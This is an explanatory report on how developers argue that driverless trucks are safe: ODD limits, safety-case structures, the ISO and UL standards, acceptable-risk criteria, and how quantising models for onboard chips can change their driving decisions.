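# Safety assurance of onboard AI in autonomous trucks, beyond perception performance

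## What has to be assured when no one is in the cab

A driverless truck is a heavy goods vehicle that drives itself over a route, or a set part of one, with nobody in the cab who could take the wheel. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) send data to computers in the vehicle, where software identifies what is on the road and determines how the truck should respond. Much of that software consists of models trained on examples. When these models run on the truck's computers rather than in a data centre, engineers call this onboard AI, or edge deployment. The hardware and software that together do the whole driving task are called the automated driving system, or ADS.

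The industry grades driving automation on SAE International's scale from 0 to 5, where driverless trucks are Level 4. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, describes a Level 4 system as having full responsibility for driving within limited service zones, with no human driver present and remote help available. The responsibility matters most. At Level 3 a person must take over when the system asks, whereas a Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if it cannot go on. This applies even when someone is in the cab, and many Level 4 trucks do carry an observer.

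The limited zone is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the developer built the system. Aurora, a Pittsburgh company that hauls freight in Texas, describes its ODD in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). The ODD covers public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph, by day and night, in suburban and urban areas, including dense traffic. Aurora's software blocks autonomous driving outside the ODD and restricts routes by road type, road speed and traffic-control devices.

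### From sensor to brake

Suppose a truck is travelling at 65 mph and a car well ahead starts to brake. The cameras detect the brake lights, the radar picks up the car even through rain or fog, and the lidar measures its distance. Aurora's long-range lidar also measures relative speed directly, so the software can immediately detect whether the gap is closing. Perception software combines these signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Localisation software uses a detailed map and several sensors to locate the truck in its lane.

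The software next predicts what each road user will do over the following seconds. The car may slow gently, stop suddenly or leave the lane. A planner then chooses a path and speed for the truck that fit those predictions. Aurora's planner follows fixed rules written by engineers, such as stopping at red lights, which the company calls invariants. Within those rules, it imitates what expert drivers did. Control software turns the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. In the last step, actuation, the brakes engage and the truck slows. The loop repeats continuously as new sensor data come in.

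Each stage works from the output of the stage before it. The planner receives only a list of objects and some guesses about them. A mistake or delay early in the chain reaches the brakes unless something later in the chain catches it.

An autonomous truck has to process its sensor data and make driving decisions on board. At 65 mph it covers 29 metres per second, or about 3 metres in a tenth of a second. If it relied on a data centre for instructions, the delay would vary with the signal, and no instructions would arrive where there was no coverage. Even a connection that was fast on average could fail just as the car ahead braked. Running the models on board means they must fit within the limits of the vehicle's computers, power supply and cooling. Fong notes that vision-language models, which interpret images with the help of text and might cope better with odd situations, still appear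 too slow for real-time use.

The truck can still rely on a network for slower decisions, such as those involving remote assistance. Remote assistants advise or authorise the truck from a distance but do not steer it. In Aurora's design, a trigger on the truck can bring in a remote specialist to review a situation. Often the same trigger also starts the truck towards a safe stop, so the truck need not wait for the specialist's answer.

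### Why detection scores leave the question open

Developers usually grade perception by precision, recall and range. Precision is the share of reported objects that exist. Recall is the share of real objects that the system reports. Range is how far away it can reliably report them. Poor scores show that a truck is unfit to drive, but good scores are not enough to show that it is fit, partly because they are averages.

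Recall, the share of real objects that a system detects, does not reflect how dangerous a miss is. For example, a hypothetical system that finds 999 of 1,000 objects scores 99.9% whether the missing object was a parked car on the far side of a fence or a person standing in the truck's lane. Averaging over frames (the successive snapshots that the sensors deliver) also hides whether misses are consecutive. Suppose the system processes ten frames a second and misses one object in 20 frames out of 600. Recall for that object is 96.7% however the misses are distributed. The tracking software fills in scattered misses, but 20 in a row leave the object undetected for two seconds, in which the truck travels 58 metres. Precision similarly does not reflect how long a phantom object lasts. A phantom that lasts for one frame does no harm, but one that lasts long enough to trigger hard braking on a motorway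 endangers whoever is behind.

Range figures need at least as much care. Aurora says its lidar tracks objects more than 450 metres away and, at highway speeds, detects them nearly nine seconds earlier than conventional lidar. In CBS News' *When will driverless 18-wheelers hit North Texas highways?*, the company's president, Ossa Fisher, gave higher figures: a range of ten football fields and a lead of 37 seconds over the average human. A truck at 65 mph would reach a stationary obstacle ten football fields away in about 31 seconds, which is less than the claimed lead, so the two figures cannot both be right at that speed. Even with a correct range figure, we would know only how early the software could begin to respond.

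In this hypothetical case, perception makes no mistakes. A loaded truck is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second) in the right-hand lane, and a pickup is moving along the shoulder at 11 mph (5 metres a second). The truck's perception system detects the pickup at 400 metres and labels and locates it correctly in every frame. It also detects a coach in the lane to the left. The prediction software predicts that the pickup will stay on the shoulder, as vehicles there nearly always do. When the gap has closed to 100 metres, the pickup swings into the truck's lane.

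For 1.5 seconds the prediction software classifies the sideways movement as a wobble, and the planner holds the truck's speed while the gap shrinks by 36 metres. If the truck can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 72 metres to slow to the pickup's speed, but only 64 remain. It hits the pickup with a speed difference of about 18 mph. The truck would have avoided the collision if it had started braking within 1.1 seconds.

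Precision and recall on this drive are both 100%. The developer should grade prediction as well, but a prediction score is also an average, and always predicting that vehicles on the shoulder will stay there would score very well. The harm came from one wrong prediction about one vehicle, which the truck kept for slightly too long when the planner had no free lane to move into. To find such a case, somebody has to look at what the whole truck did and when.

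### What a heavy truck changes

A loaded American tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, about twenty times as much as a passenger car. It takes longer to stop, and whatever it hits absorbs far more energy. Fong puts trucking-related deaths in the United States at over five thousand a year, nearly all involving human drivers, and says a failure on the freeway can be disastrous because of the truck's weight and velocity. His view that better combinations of sensors have largely removed this barrier to automation seems premature. Better sensors make detection earlier and more reliable, but that would not have helped the truck in the invented case.

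Because the trailer pivots at a joint, a sharp swerve that a car would survive can jackknife the truck or roll it over, which leaves the planner fewer safe maneuvers in an emergency. The truck also needs a longer gap to change lanes. Aurora hauls dry vans, refrigerated trailers and intermodal containers, and the load changes how the truck brakes and corners from one trip to the next.

Assurance also has to cover where the truck stops when its ADS cannot continue. The truck should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable and reasonably safe end state such as being parked out of traffic. Aurora's trucks slow down when dirt or weather degrades the sensors, and in severe cases they look for a safe place to pull over and wait. A robotaxi on a city street can often find a kerb, but the best place available on an interstate may be a shoulder with traffic passing at 70 mph a few feet away, and some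 stretches have no shoulder. John Nohinek, a lawyer who represents people injured in truck crashes, raised this problem with CBS News, citing the barriers, lane closures and missing shoulders on I-20 and I-30 around Dallas.

A stopped truck is also a hazard to everyone who comes up behind it. A human driver would get out and set up warning devices on the road. Financial Express reports that the federal agency that regulates trucking granted a five-year exemption in October 2026 that lets Level 4 trucks use beacons on the cab instead. For a burst tyre, Aurora sends an employee, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). "If in doubt, stop" is therefore a poor rule for a truck, and the developer has to show that stopping is less risky than driving on.

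### The argument that replaces the driver

A safety case usually brings all this together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries relied on safety cases before truck developers did. The top-level claim might be that a certain truck is acceptably safe to run without a driver between Dallas and Houston. That claim is split into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can inspect.

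Aurora keeps separate safety cases for separate uses. The case for trucks with trained operators in the cab includes claims about hiring, training and procedures, and about whether a person can control the vehicle when the software errs. Those claims no longer apply once the operators leave. In the invented scenario, an alert operator might well have noticed the pickup's front wheels turning and braked in time, and the safety case for a supervised truck could rely on that. Without an operator, the safety case has to show either that such errors are rare enough or that another part of the truck catches them.

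An operator in the cab made up for much more than bad predictions. Without one, somebody must show that the software on the truck behaves as the tested software did, that its decisions arrive in time, and that failures end in a safe state. They also need evidence that the truck can handle situations too rare to turn up in test driving, and that engineers' explanations of what it did are correct. A detection score is only a small part of the evidence for any of these.

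### Who runs trucks with an empty cab

A truck described as "driverless" may still have someone aboard. Aurora started commercial runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with no one at the wheel. WPXI's *Aurora Innovation takes observers out of the driver's seat* reports that PACCAR, which makes the trucks, soon asked for an observer behind the wheel because that generation of trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer did not interact with the truck and could have sat anywhere, and it kept calling the runs driverless.

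Aurora removed the observer from part of its fleet in July 2026. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes new International trucks with nobody in the front seats, which started on the Dallas–Houston route and which Aurora plans to use across its ten routes in the southern United States. On some trips an employee from the roadside-assistance team sits in the rear seat, but Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises. PACCAR and Volvo had not yet fully approved running without an observer, according to a Morgan Stanley note in FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. Aurora's total of nearly 440,000 driverless miles dates from the end of June, before the new trucks started, so somebody was in the cab for almost all of them.

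Salisbury (2026) reports in *Lidl and Einride put Germany's first cab-less electric truck on public roads* that the Swedish company Einride uses a truck with no cab to carry goods on public roads from a Lidl distribution centre near Kassel to a nearby supermarket, under a federal permit. Gatik, an American company, removed the safety driver from a box truck on a short fixed route for Walmart in Arkansas in 2021. Both services are very different from running a loaded tractor-trailer on an interstate. Guthrie (2026) reports in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* that Bot Auto, a Houston company, has chosen remote assistants based in the United States, but this does not show how often its cabs are empty.

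Volvo and the Canadian developer Waabi have not yet gone driverless. They began hauling customer freight between Dallas and Houston in October 2026, according to WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026). In December, Waabi added cement runs from Dallas to a building site in West Texas, on highways and city streets. The Russian-language report *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026) puts Waabi's first driverless operation in 2027, on Volvo trucks. Volvo's autonomous division, which also works with Aurora, still had someone behind the wheel in September and planned to go driverless early in 2027.

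Kodiak, a Californian company, runs trucks both with and without people in the cab. Truck News' *Kodiak begins autonomous freight hauling with Roehl Transport* (2026) reports that customers in the Permian Basin, the oilfield region of West Texas, have run its trucks with no one in the cab since December 2024, and that the number working for Atlas Energy Solutions rose from 20 to 28 in the first quarter of 2026. Kodiak's highway trucks still carry people. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that the company plans to remove the observer from its Dallas–Houston run by the end of 2026. That had not happened by 1 December, when *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described Kodiak as still nearing its driverless highway debut.

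Kodiak says it is waiting for its safety case. The company publishes a readiness figure, the percentage of claims and evidence in the case that are "materially complete". *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo* gives it as 96% at the end of September, up from the 93% that Kodiak AI (2026) announced earlier that month. The figure measures how much of the argument Kodiak considers finished, not the probability that the truck is safe. The remaining 4% could be routine paperwork or the hardest claims in the case.

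## Turning hazards into claims that can be checked

Kodiak's engineers have written down each of their claims, so the company can count them. A claim about the truck usually starts with something that could go wrong on the road. The developer defines the ODD, lists the hazards the truck could present within it, looks for the causes of each hazard, writes requirements to prevent it or limit the harm, and gathers evidence that the truck meets them. Engineers repeat these steps many times because a test can reveal an unlisted hazard, and because the easiest way to address a hazard is sometimes to narrow the ODD.

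The ODD comes first because it determines which hazards belong on the list. At its driverless launch, Aurora allowed its trucks to run in sustained winds up to 25 mph and gusts up to 35 mph, limits that an assessor can compare with a weather record. It also allowed any weather in which it understood how its system would behave, and gave light to medium rain as an example. Nobody outside the company can check that condition without knowing how many millimetres an hour count as medium, and how a truck already on the road would detect that the rain had passed the limit. Aurora presumably has numerical limits internally.

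Aurora uses "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm observable in the behaviour of the whole vehicle. "The truck does not slow for a stopped vehicle" is a hazard, while "the lidar fails" is not a hazard but a possible cause of one. Listing hazards this way keeps the list short enough to finish, since one hazard can have dozens of causes. The truck might also not slow because mud covers a lens, the perception model was never trained on unlit trailers, or a technician mounted a sensor two degrees off.

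Aurora looks for causes of hazards in the design, the system's performance, misuse, and faults and failures. Its engineers then write verifiable requirements. "The truck shall respond appropriately to obstacles" would not qualify, because no test result could contradict it.

### Broken parts, and working parts that fall short

A truck can behave dangerously because something in it has broken, or because the system works as built but is inadequate. The industry uses a separate standard for each cause.

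ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor, a corrupted memory chip or a software bug that halts a process. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They take a function such as braking, suppose that it malfunctions in a particular situation, and rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the truck is in that situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Together, the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or show that ordinary quality control is enough. The level determines how rigorous the design and testing have to be. In a car, the third rating often lowers the level because the driver can brake or steer. In a truck with an empty cab, only other road users can act to avoid the harm, and they can't do much at 65 mph.

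The other standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in the performance of a component. The invented pickup that swung off the shoulder is an example, since nothing in the truck had broken. The insufficiency was in the specification if nobody had written down how soon the truck must react to a vehicle leaving the shoulder, or in the performance if that requirement existed and the prediction software failed to meet it. The pickup's swerve was the triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a system behave hazardously although no part of it is broken.

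Engineers have to separate the two kinds of cause because the remedies differ. Redundancy helps when a lidar fails, but not when a perception model misses an unlit trailer because its training data included none, since a second copy of the model would miss it too.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. Aurora, which calls its own version of the analysis BeSafe, gives an example for each of the four areas:

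| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a disabled vehicle on the shoulder, which Aurora's trucks meet daily | Area 2: an icy road |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a helicopter landing on the highway | Area 3: a load of windmill blades, for a developer who had never thought of one |

Engineers search for Area 3 scenarios by brainstorming, simulation and test driving. When they find one, it moves to Area 2. They then change the system or restrict its use, and once they have shown that this works, the scenario counts as Area 1.

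Aurora does not send trucks out when roads are icy. This restriction removes the hazard only if someone knows about the ice, and a truck can leave Dallas on a dry road and reach a frozen bridge three hours later. The restriction therefore creates a new claim, that the dispatcher or the truck will recognise ice in time, and this claim also needs evidence.

The windmill blades show how a hazard can arise from a situation the developer did not imagine. Software that has never encountered such a load might incorrectly track the vehicle carrying it. Aurora says its trucks have encountered these loads and can respond to them, so for Aurora the example no longer belongs in Area 3. Every example of Area 3 has this problem, because anyone who can name the scenario already knows about it. Aurora has also considered the helicopter, and anticipates that general object tracking would allow its trucks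 to detect one and steer around it, but an assessor should treat this as a prediction until someone tests it.

No analysis can show that Area 3 is empty. The developer can only argue that the remaining scenarios are rare enough, and the strength of that argument depends on how hard the developer searched for rare scenarios before launch.

### Components that nobody specified line by line

Engineers can write down the correct output of a brake controller for each input and test against the list, but they cannot do this for a model that recognises people. Instead, they supply labelled images, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what large general-purpose models can do after training them. A truck's perception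 software is much more predictable than those models, but no document sets out what it will do either when the truck approaches an overturned tanker.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, extends the older ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. For malfunctions, it adapts the clauses of ISO 26262. For insufficient performance, it builds on ISO 21448 and adds a causal model for tracing a wrong output to its root cause. Engineers use this analysis to derive requirements for the component. The standard also treats training data as an engineered product with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. The vehicle-level standards still cover hazard analysis.

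The document sets no detailed requirements for how good the model must be, because its drafters thought the applications varied too much and the technology was changing too fast. Conforming to it therefore does not show that a particular truck is safe, and the developer still has to argue that it is.

AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, sets out how to construct the part of the argument that concerns a learned component. The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and the method has six stages. For a model that detects stopped vehicles, they would go roughly as follows:

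1. Engineers establish what the whole truck needs from the model, for example early warning of any vehicle standing in the lane.
2. They turn this into requirements for the model itself. Some concern performance, such as the distance at which it must detect the vehicle. Others concern robustness, such as coping with rain, glare and darkness.
3. They specify the data and show that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Ten thousand daytime cars would not make up for having no unlit trailers.
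4. They train the model and record why they chose its design and settings.
5. They verify it on data that played no part in training.
6. They integrate it into the truck and check that it still meets its requirements there.

Each stage produces evidence and an accompanying piece of argument. The second stage is the easiest to get wrong, because a model can meet all its requirements even if they are incomplete.

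UL 4600 has the widest scope of these documents, covering the safety argument for the entire vehicle and its life cycle. It assumes that no human supervises the driving. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, gives examples of questions a developer should be able to answer, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor or a pedestrian unexpectedly enters the road. For each of thousands of such questions, the safety case should describe the system's response, the timing it assumes, the supporting tests and the remaining risk. UL 4600 does not prescribe any particular technology. Gatik bases its safety case framework on the standard.

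Beuse and Lieu (2023), in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, which they wrote for Aurora, note that the standard also deliberately leaves out road testing of prototypes under human supervision, so Aurora had to write its own claims about that testing.

A safety case should name the editions it relies on, because most of these documents are under revision. ISO 26262 is still in its second edition, from 2018, and its part on the concept phase, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), remains active. ISO has sent its members a draft replacement for the software part, and UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast the complete third edition for 2027. ISO 21448 is in its first edition, and the second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, was a working draft in July 2026. ISO lists the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised". UL 4600 is in its third edition,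 which added trucks to its scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

### Goals, strategies and evidence

A safety case with hundreds of claims needs a layout that people can follow. Many developers use Goal Structuring Notation to draw the argument as a tree. Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) was the first community standard for the notation, and a third version followed in 2021.

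Each claim is a goal, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram below the goal, explains how the author has divided it into smaller goals. The branches end in circles, which stand for evidence such as a test report. Other symbols show assumptions and context, such as the ODD. A reader can follow the tree down from a claim to see how the developer supports it, or up from a test to see why it matters.

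Claims–Arguments–Evidence is an alternative layout with much the same content, in which the argument is the rule that justifies moving from the evidence to the claim. The choice of layout matters less than how the developer writes the lowest-level claims, the detailed statements that tests have to support. *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) describes a new best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, that concentrates on these claims and works with either layout.

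The strategy deserves the closest reading because it can leave out a hazard. Suppose a developer supports the goal "safe in bad weather" by arguing over rain, fog and snow, with excellent evidence for all three. The tree looks complete, but it omits crosswinds, which can push an empty trailer out of its lane. More evidence on rain, fog and snow would not fill that gap. The discussion of the launch decision covers how assessors look for such omissions.

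Aurora has published the top four levels of its tree, which it calls the Safety Case Framework. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this into five, which it numbers G1 to G5:

- G1, proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- G2, fail-safe: it is acceptably safe when there are faults and failures.
- G3, continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves every identified safety issue that poses an unreasonable risk.
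- G4, resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- G5, trustworthy: the company itself is trustworthy.

The pickup collision would count against G1 rather than G2, even though G2 is the "fail-safe" claim. G3 covers only issues already identified, so the search for unknown hazards has to appear elsewhere in the tree. G5 concerns the company, because a test report is weak evidence if the people who produced it were under pressure to pass the truck.

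Aurora draws the claims for each of its safety cases from this framework. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving with an operator behind the wheel, almost 500 without one, and about 550 for trucks that customers own and run. Each claim goes to a team, and Beuse and Lieu stress that a single named person should be responsible for it. This is difficult when software, hardware and operations all contribute to a claim.

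Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) describes two kinds of evidence for the lowest-level claims. Product evidence consists of specifications, test plans and results. Process evidence shows that people produced these systematically and with enough review and independence. For a braking test, the results are product evidence, and a record that someone outside the test team checked the instruments is process evidence, without which the results may be meaningless.

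### One claim, worked down to its evidence

In this invented example, a developer wants to show that its loaded truck, driving at night at up to 65 mph (29 metres a second), will stop before it hits a stationary vehicle in its lane, even if that vehicle has no lights on. The developer cannot rely on changing lanes, because the next lane may be full.

The engineers assume the truck can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared on a wet road, so it needs 168 metres to stop. They require the brakes to take hold within two seconds of the vehicle coming into clear view at 250 metres. This delay, from an event in the world to the truck's brakes or steering responding, is the end-to-end latency. In two seconds the truck covers 58 metres, so it stops with 24 metres to spare.

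Aurora's trucks cruise at 65 mph but may go up to 75 to merge or overtake. By the same calculation, the hypothetical truck would need 292 metres to stop from 75 mph on a wet road, so it would hit the vehicle. Its developer would have to lower the truck's speed limit on wet roads or show that it can respond from further away.

The developer then divides the claim into five branches:

| Branch | Sub-claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
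|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The truck detects any vehicle standing in its lane from 250 metres | Night tests on a track with dark cars, trailers and motorcycles at various angles, plus recordings of real night drives | One type of vehicle that it repeatedly detects late, however good the average |
| Timing | The brakes take hold within two seconds | Measurements from sensor to brake on the truck itself, with its computers at their busiest | A run that takes longer than two seconds |
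| Fallback | After losing a sensor, the truck slows to a speed that the remaining sensors can support | Tests in which engineers disable sensors at speed | The truck holds its speed, or stops in a live lane with a usable shoulder beside it |
| Rare events | The truck also stops for unusual vehicles and in unusual scenes | Simulated and staged variants, such as an overturned trailer or an overhanging load | A credible variant that the truck fails or that nobody tried |
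| Explanation | The truck brakes because of the standing vehicle, and its records show this | Replays of the recording with the vehicle edited out | The truck brakes anyway |

The fallback branch needs its own calculation. Suppose that without the long-range lidar the truck can detect a standing vehicle only from 120 metres. To stop with 20 metres to spare on a wet road, it must drive no faster than 40 mph. Slowing from 65 to 40 mph takes more than four seconds even at full wet-road braking, and during that time the truck is going too fast to stop with that margin. Testing cannot remove this risk, so the developer has to argue that a sensor failure and a standing vehicle will hardly ever coincide. It must also show that dirt or spray, which could both cause the failure and hide the vehicle, does not make the coincidence more likely.

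In the rare-events branch, one variant disproves the original claim. The truck is following a van, which swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car 80 metres ahead. Even on a dry road, braking at 4 metres per second squared with no delay, the truck would need 105 metres to stop, so it would hit the car however good its software is. The developer has to exclude vehicles hidden by traffic until the last moment from the original claim and add a separate claim for them, perhaps that the truck keeps a gap from which it can stop, or that radar can detect the car past the van. Tests on an open road alone would not have revealed this problem.

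The explanation branch matters for investigating crashes, but it also affects whether the tests count as evidence. Suppose the track team always placed its dark trailer beside the same row of cones, and the truck had learned to brake for the cones. It would pass every test even though the claim was false. A faithful explanation, one that gives the actual cause of the decision and not just a plausible reason, would have revealed the mistake, as would a single replay without the trailer.

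### How safe is "acceptably safe"?

The worked claim specifies what the truck must do but not how often it may fail. Someone also has to define "acceptably" in the claim at the top of the tree. Regulators and developers use several criteria, and a truck could satisfy one while failing another.

The least demanding standard is to be safer than the average driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British Department for Transport's consultation on safety principles, lists this as one of three options that the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered. In the United States, a bill called the BUILD America 250 Act would set a similar standard for trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a manufacturer's safety case would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system.

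Proving this takes crash rates from a great many miles on comparable roads. The safety comparison that the department cites covers the 56.7 million miles that Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven without a driver by January 2025. By June 2026, Aurora had driven less than a hundredth of that distance without a driver. The developer also has to choose which drivers and roads to average over. Professional truck drivers on an interstate in daylight are a different benchmark from all drivers, including drunk ones, on all roads. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences like these.

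Britain has chosen a stricter standard than the average driver, since that average includes people who are tired, distracted or intoxicated. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers, and the department's draft makes equivalence the minimum. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which could take effect in early 2027, has nearly the same wording. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the British standard and 39% opposed it. Some thought it too low for a machine that never tires, while others doubted that automated vehicles could reach it.

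The department plans to test for this standard through behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. The advantage of testing behaviour is that a developer can demonstrate it before launch, in simulation, on a track and on the road. The department then infers that vehicles that behave this way will also make the roads safer overall. This inference is the weak step, because a driving examiner can assume that a human who passes the test will recognise an overturned lorry, after a lifetime of seeing and understanding the world, but nobody can assume that of a learned model. The behavioural tests therefore need the rare-events branch alongside them.

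The department declined to set a numerical target. British deployments will for some time be too small to give statistically significant results, police records of collisions are unreliable in some regions, and crash statistics become available only after the decision to authorise the vehicle.

Engineering standards use a different criterion, the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 21448 defines safety of the intended functionality this way, and the draft UN regulation has the same aim. Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) gives the phrase its own heading. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering firm, makes it one of two principles in its risk framework for automated vehicles. The other is that new technology should help make road transport safe for everyone.

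To meet this criterion, a developer shows that the remaining risk from each hazard is low enough, which it can do without waiting for crash statistics. The developer also cannot excuse a known fault by showing that its trucks crash less often than an average driver. If it knows that its truck detects unlit trailers late and could fix the fault cheaply, leaving it unfixed is unreasonable however few crashes the fleet has. However, there is no agreed threshold for "unreasonable", and the developer usually proposes one despite its commercial interest in launching the truck.

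Another criterion is who bears the risk. In an invented example, human-driven trucks on a network injure 90 people in vehicles and 10 pedestrians each year, while automated trucks covering the same mileage would injure 50 and 20. Total injuries would fall by 30%, making the automated trucks safer overall than the average human driver, but injuries to pedestrians would double.

The department writes that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group. Its draft principle is looser. It would have vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which seems to permit a proportionate increase. Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, object to the same principle's wording that vehicles should "seek to minimise" risk, and want a duty to take active steps. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (*Public invited to have their say on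 self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026), so the final wording may differ.

For a highway truck, this criterion would require separate results, rather than one combined pass rate, for motorcyclists, people standing beside broken-down vehicles, and road workers and tow-truck crews on the shoulder. Aurora notes that its trucks rarely meet pedestrians or other vulnerable road users on the highway, so crash records will provide little evidence about these groups for years. Until then, the evidence would have to come mostly from staged and simulated encounters.

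## Showing that the software on the truck behaves like the software that was tested

A staged encounter with a tow-truck crew tests one build of the software. Engineers train a model on data-centre computers and often run their simulations there too. They then shrink the model, convert it to run on the truck's chips and connect it to the rest of the ADS. If any of these steps changes the model's decisions, the earlier results describe a different model from the one on the truck. The safety case therefore needs a claim, supported by its own evidence, that the deployed software behaves like the tested software.

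### From the training computer to the truck

A trained model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and instructions for combining them with sensor data. Each weight commonly takes up 32 bits of memory during training. Quantisation rounds the weights to coarser numbers, often 8-bit integers (INT8), which have only 256 possible values. The model then needs about a quarter of the memory and usually runs faster, though not on every chip. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same image classifier on four processors. INT8 roughly doubled its speed on the two with a special instruction for integer arithmetic. On the two without it, the INT8 version took about 1.7 times as long as the original.

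The converter also has to round the values that pass between the model's layers, and engineers estimate the range of those values by running a few hundred sample inputs through the model, a step called calibration. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a driving model calibrated on 256 simulated frames, picked at random to reflect typical driving. A sample like that may well contain no overturned trailer. If a real one produces values outside the calibrated range, the converted model cuts them off at the range's limit. If the sample does include extreme frames, a single outlier can widen the range and make the rounding coarser for all the other values.

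Pruning deletes weights or whole units of the network that seem to contribute little. Engineers often follow it with distillation, training the smaller model to imitate the original.

A compiler then turns the model into operations that a particular chip can run. It merges steps, changes the order of calculations and picks from the chip maker's ready-made routines, called kernels. *AIPC* (2026) reports that developers using Qualcomm chips have to rewrite operations that the chip does not support, and that the conversion tool may rearrange the data so that the code preparing the images no longer fits the model.

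Integration with other software can affect a model's accuracy more than quantisation does. When Shin changed how a program resized and cropped the images, accuracy fell by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the loss from quantisation. A team that tests its model with one image library and installs another on the truck could make the same change by accident.

### How rounding flips a decision

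In this invented example, the last step of a detector multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The software reports a vehicle in the lane if the total reaches 0.50. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01.

| Input | Original weight | Rounded weight | Original product | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.424 | 0.42 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| 0.50 | 0.334 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.165 |
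| 0.32 | 0.254 | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.080 |
| Total | | | 0.503 | 0.497 |

The software on the truck no longer reports the vehicle, although no weight changed by more than 0.004. The same changes would lower a more obvious vehicle's score from 0.89 to about 0.88, and the software would still report that vehicle.

Suppose the developer now compares the two versions on 10,000 labelled objects, and the original classifies 9,900 correctly. Rounding corrects 39 errors and introduces 41 new ones, so accuracy slips from 99.00% to 98.98%. But 50 of the objects are unlit trailers, and 15 of the new errors fall in this group. The original found 45 of these trailers and the converted model finds only 30, so recall drops from 90% to 60%. Errors could plausibly cluster this way because a model's confidence is often lowest on objects that were rare in its training data.

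The developer has to list every case that the original model gets right and the converted model gets wrong, and count these regressions separately for each class, because 39 better decisions about parked cars do not make up for 15 missed trailers.

A common acceptance test would have passed the invented detector, which keeps 99.98% of the original's accuracy. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a speed benchmark for vehicle computers, accepts a converted model that keeps 99% of the original's accuracy, or 99.9% for some models. The organisers chose 99% partly because published quantised versions of two driving models had fallen short of 99.9%. That is sensible for a speed contest, but it bases the threshold on what converters can currently achieve, not on what safe driving requires.

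### What experiments have measured

The invented numbers are plausible. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) compared converted image classifiers with their originals on 7,854 photographs, mostly of dogs and everyday objects. One INT8 conversion of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, changed 4.07% of the decisions, but accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because the conversion corrected 102 errors while introducing 114. The changes were concentrated among photographs where the original had only slightly preferred one answer. Every strict 32-bit conversion reproduced all of the original's decisions, so the changes came from the rounding rather than from conversion itself.

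When Rane repeated the INT8 conversion with a different set of calibration images, the two resulting models disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs. Rebuilding a model with the same tools but new calibration data therefore produces a different model.

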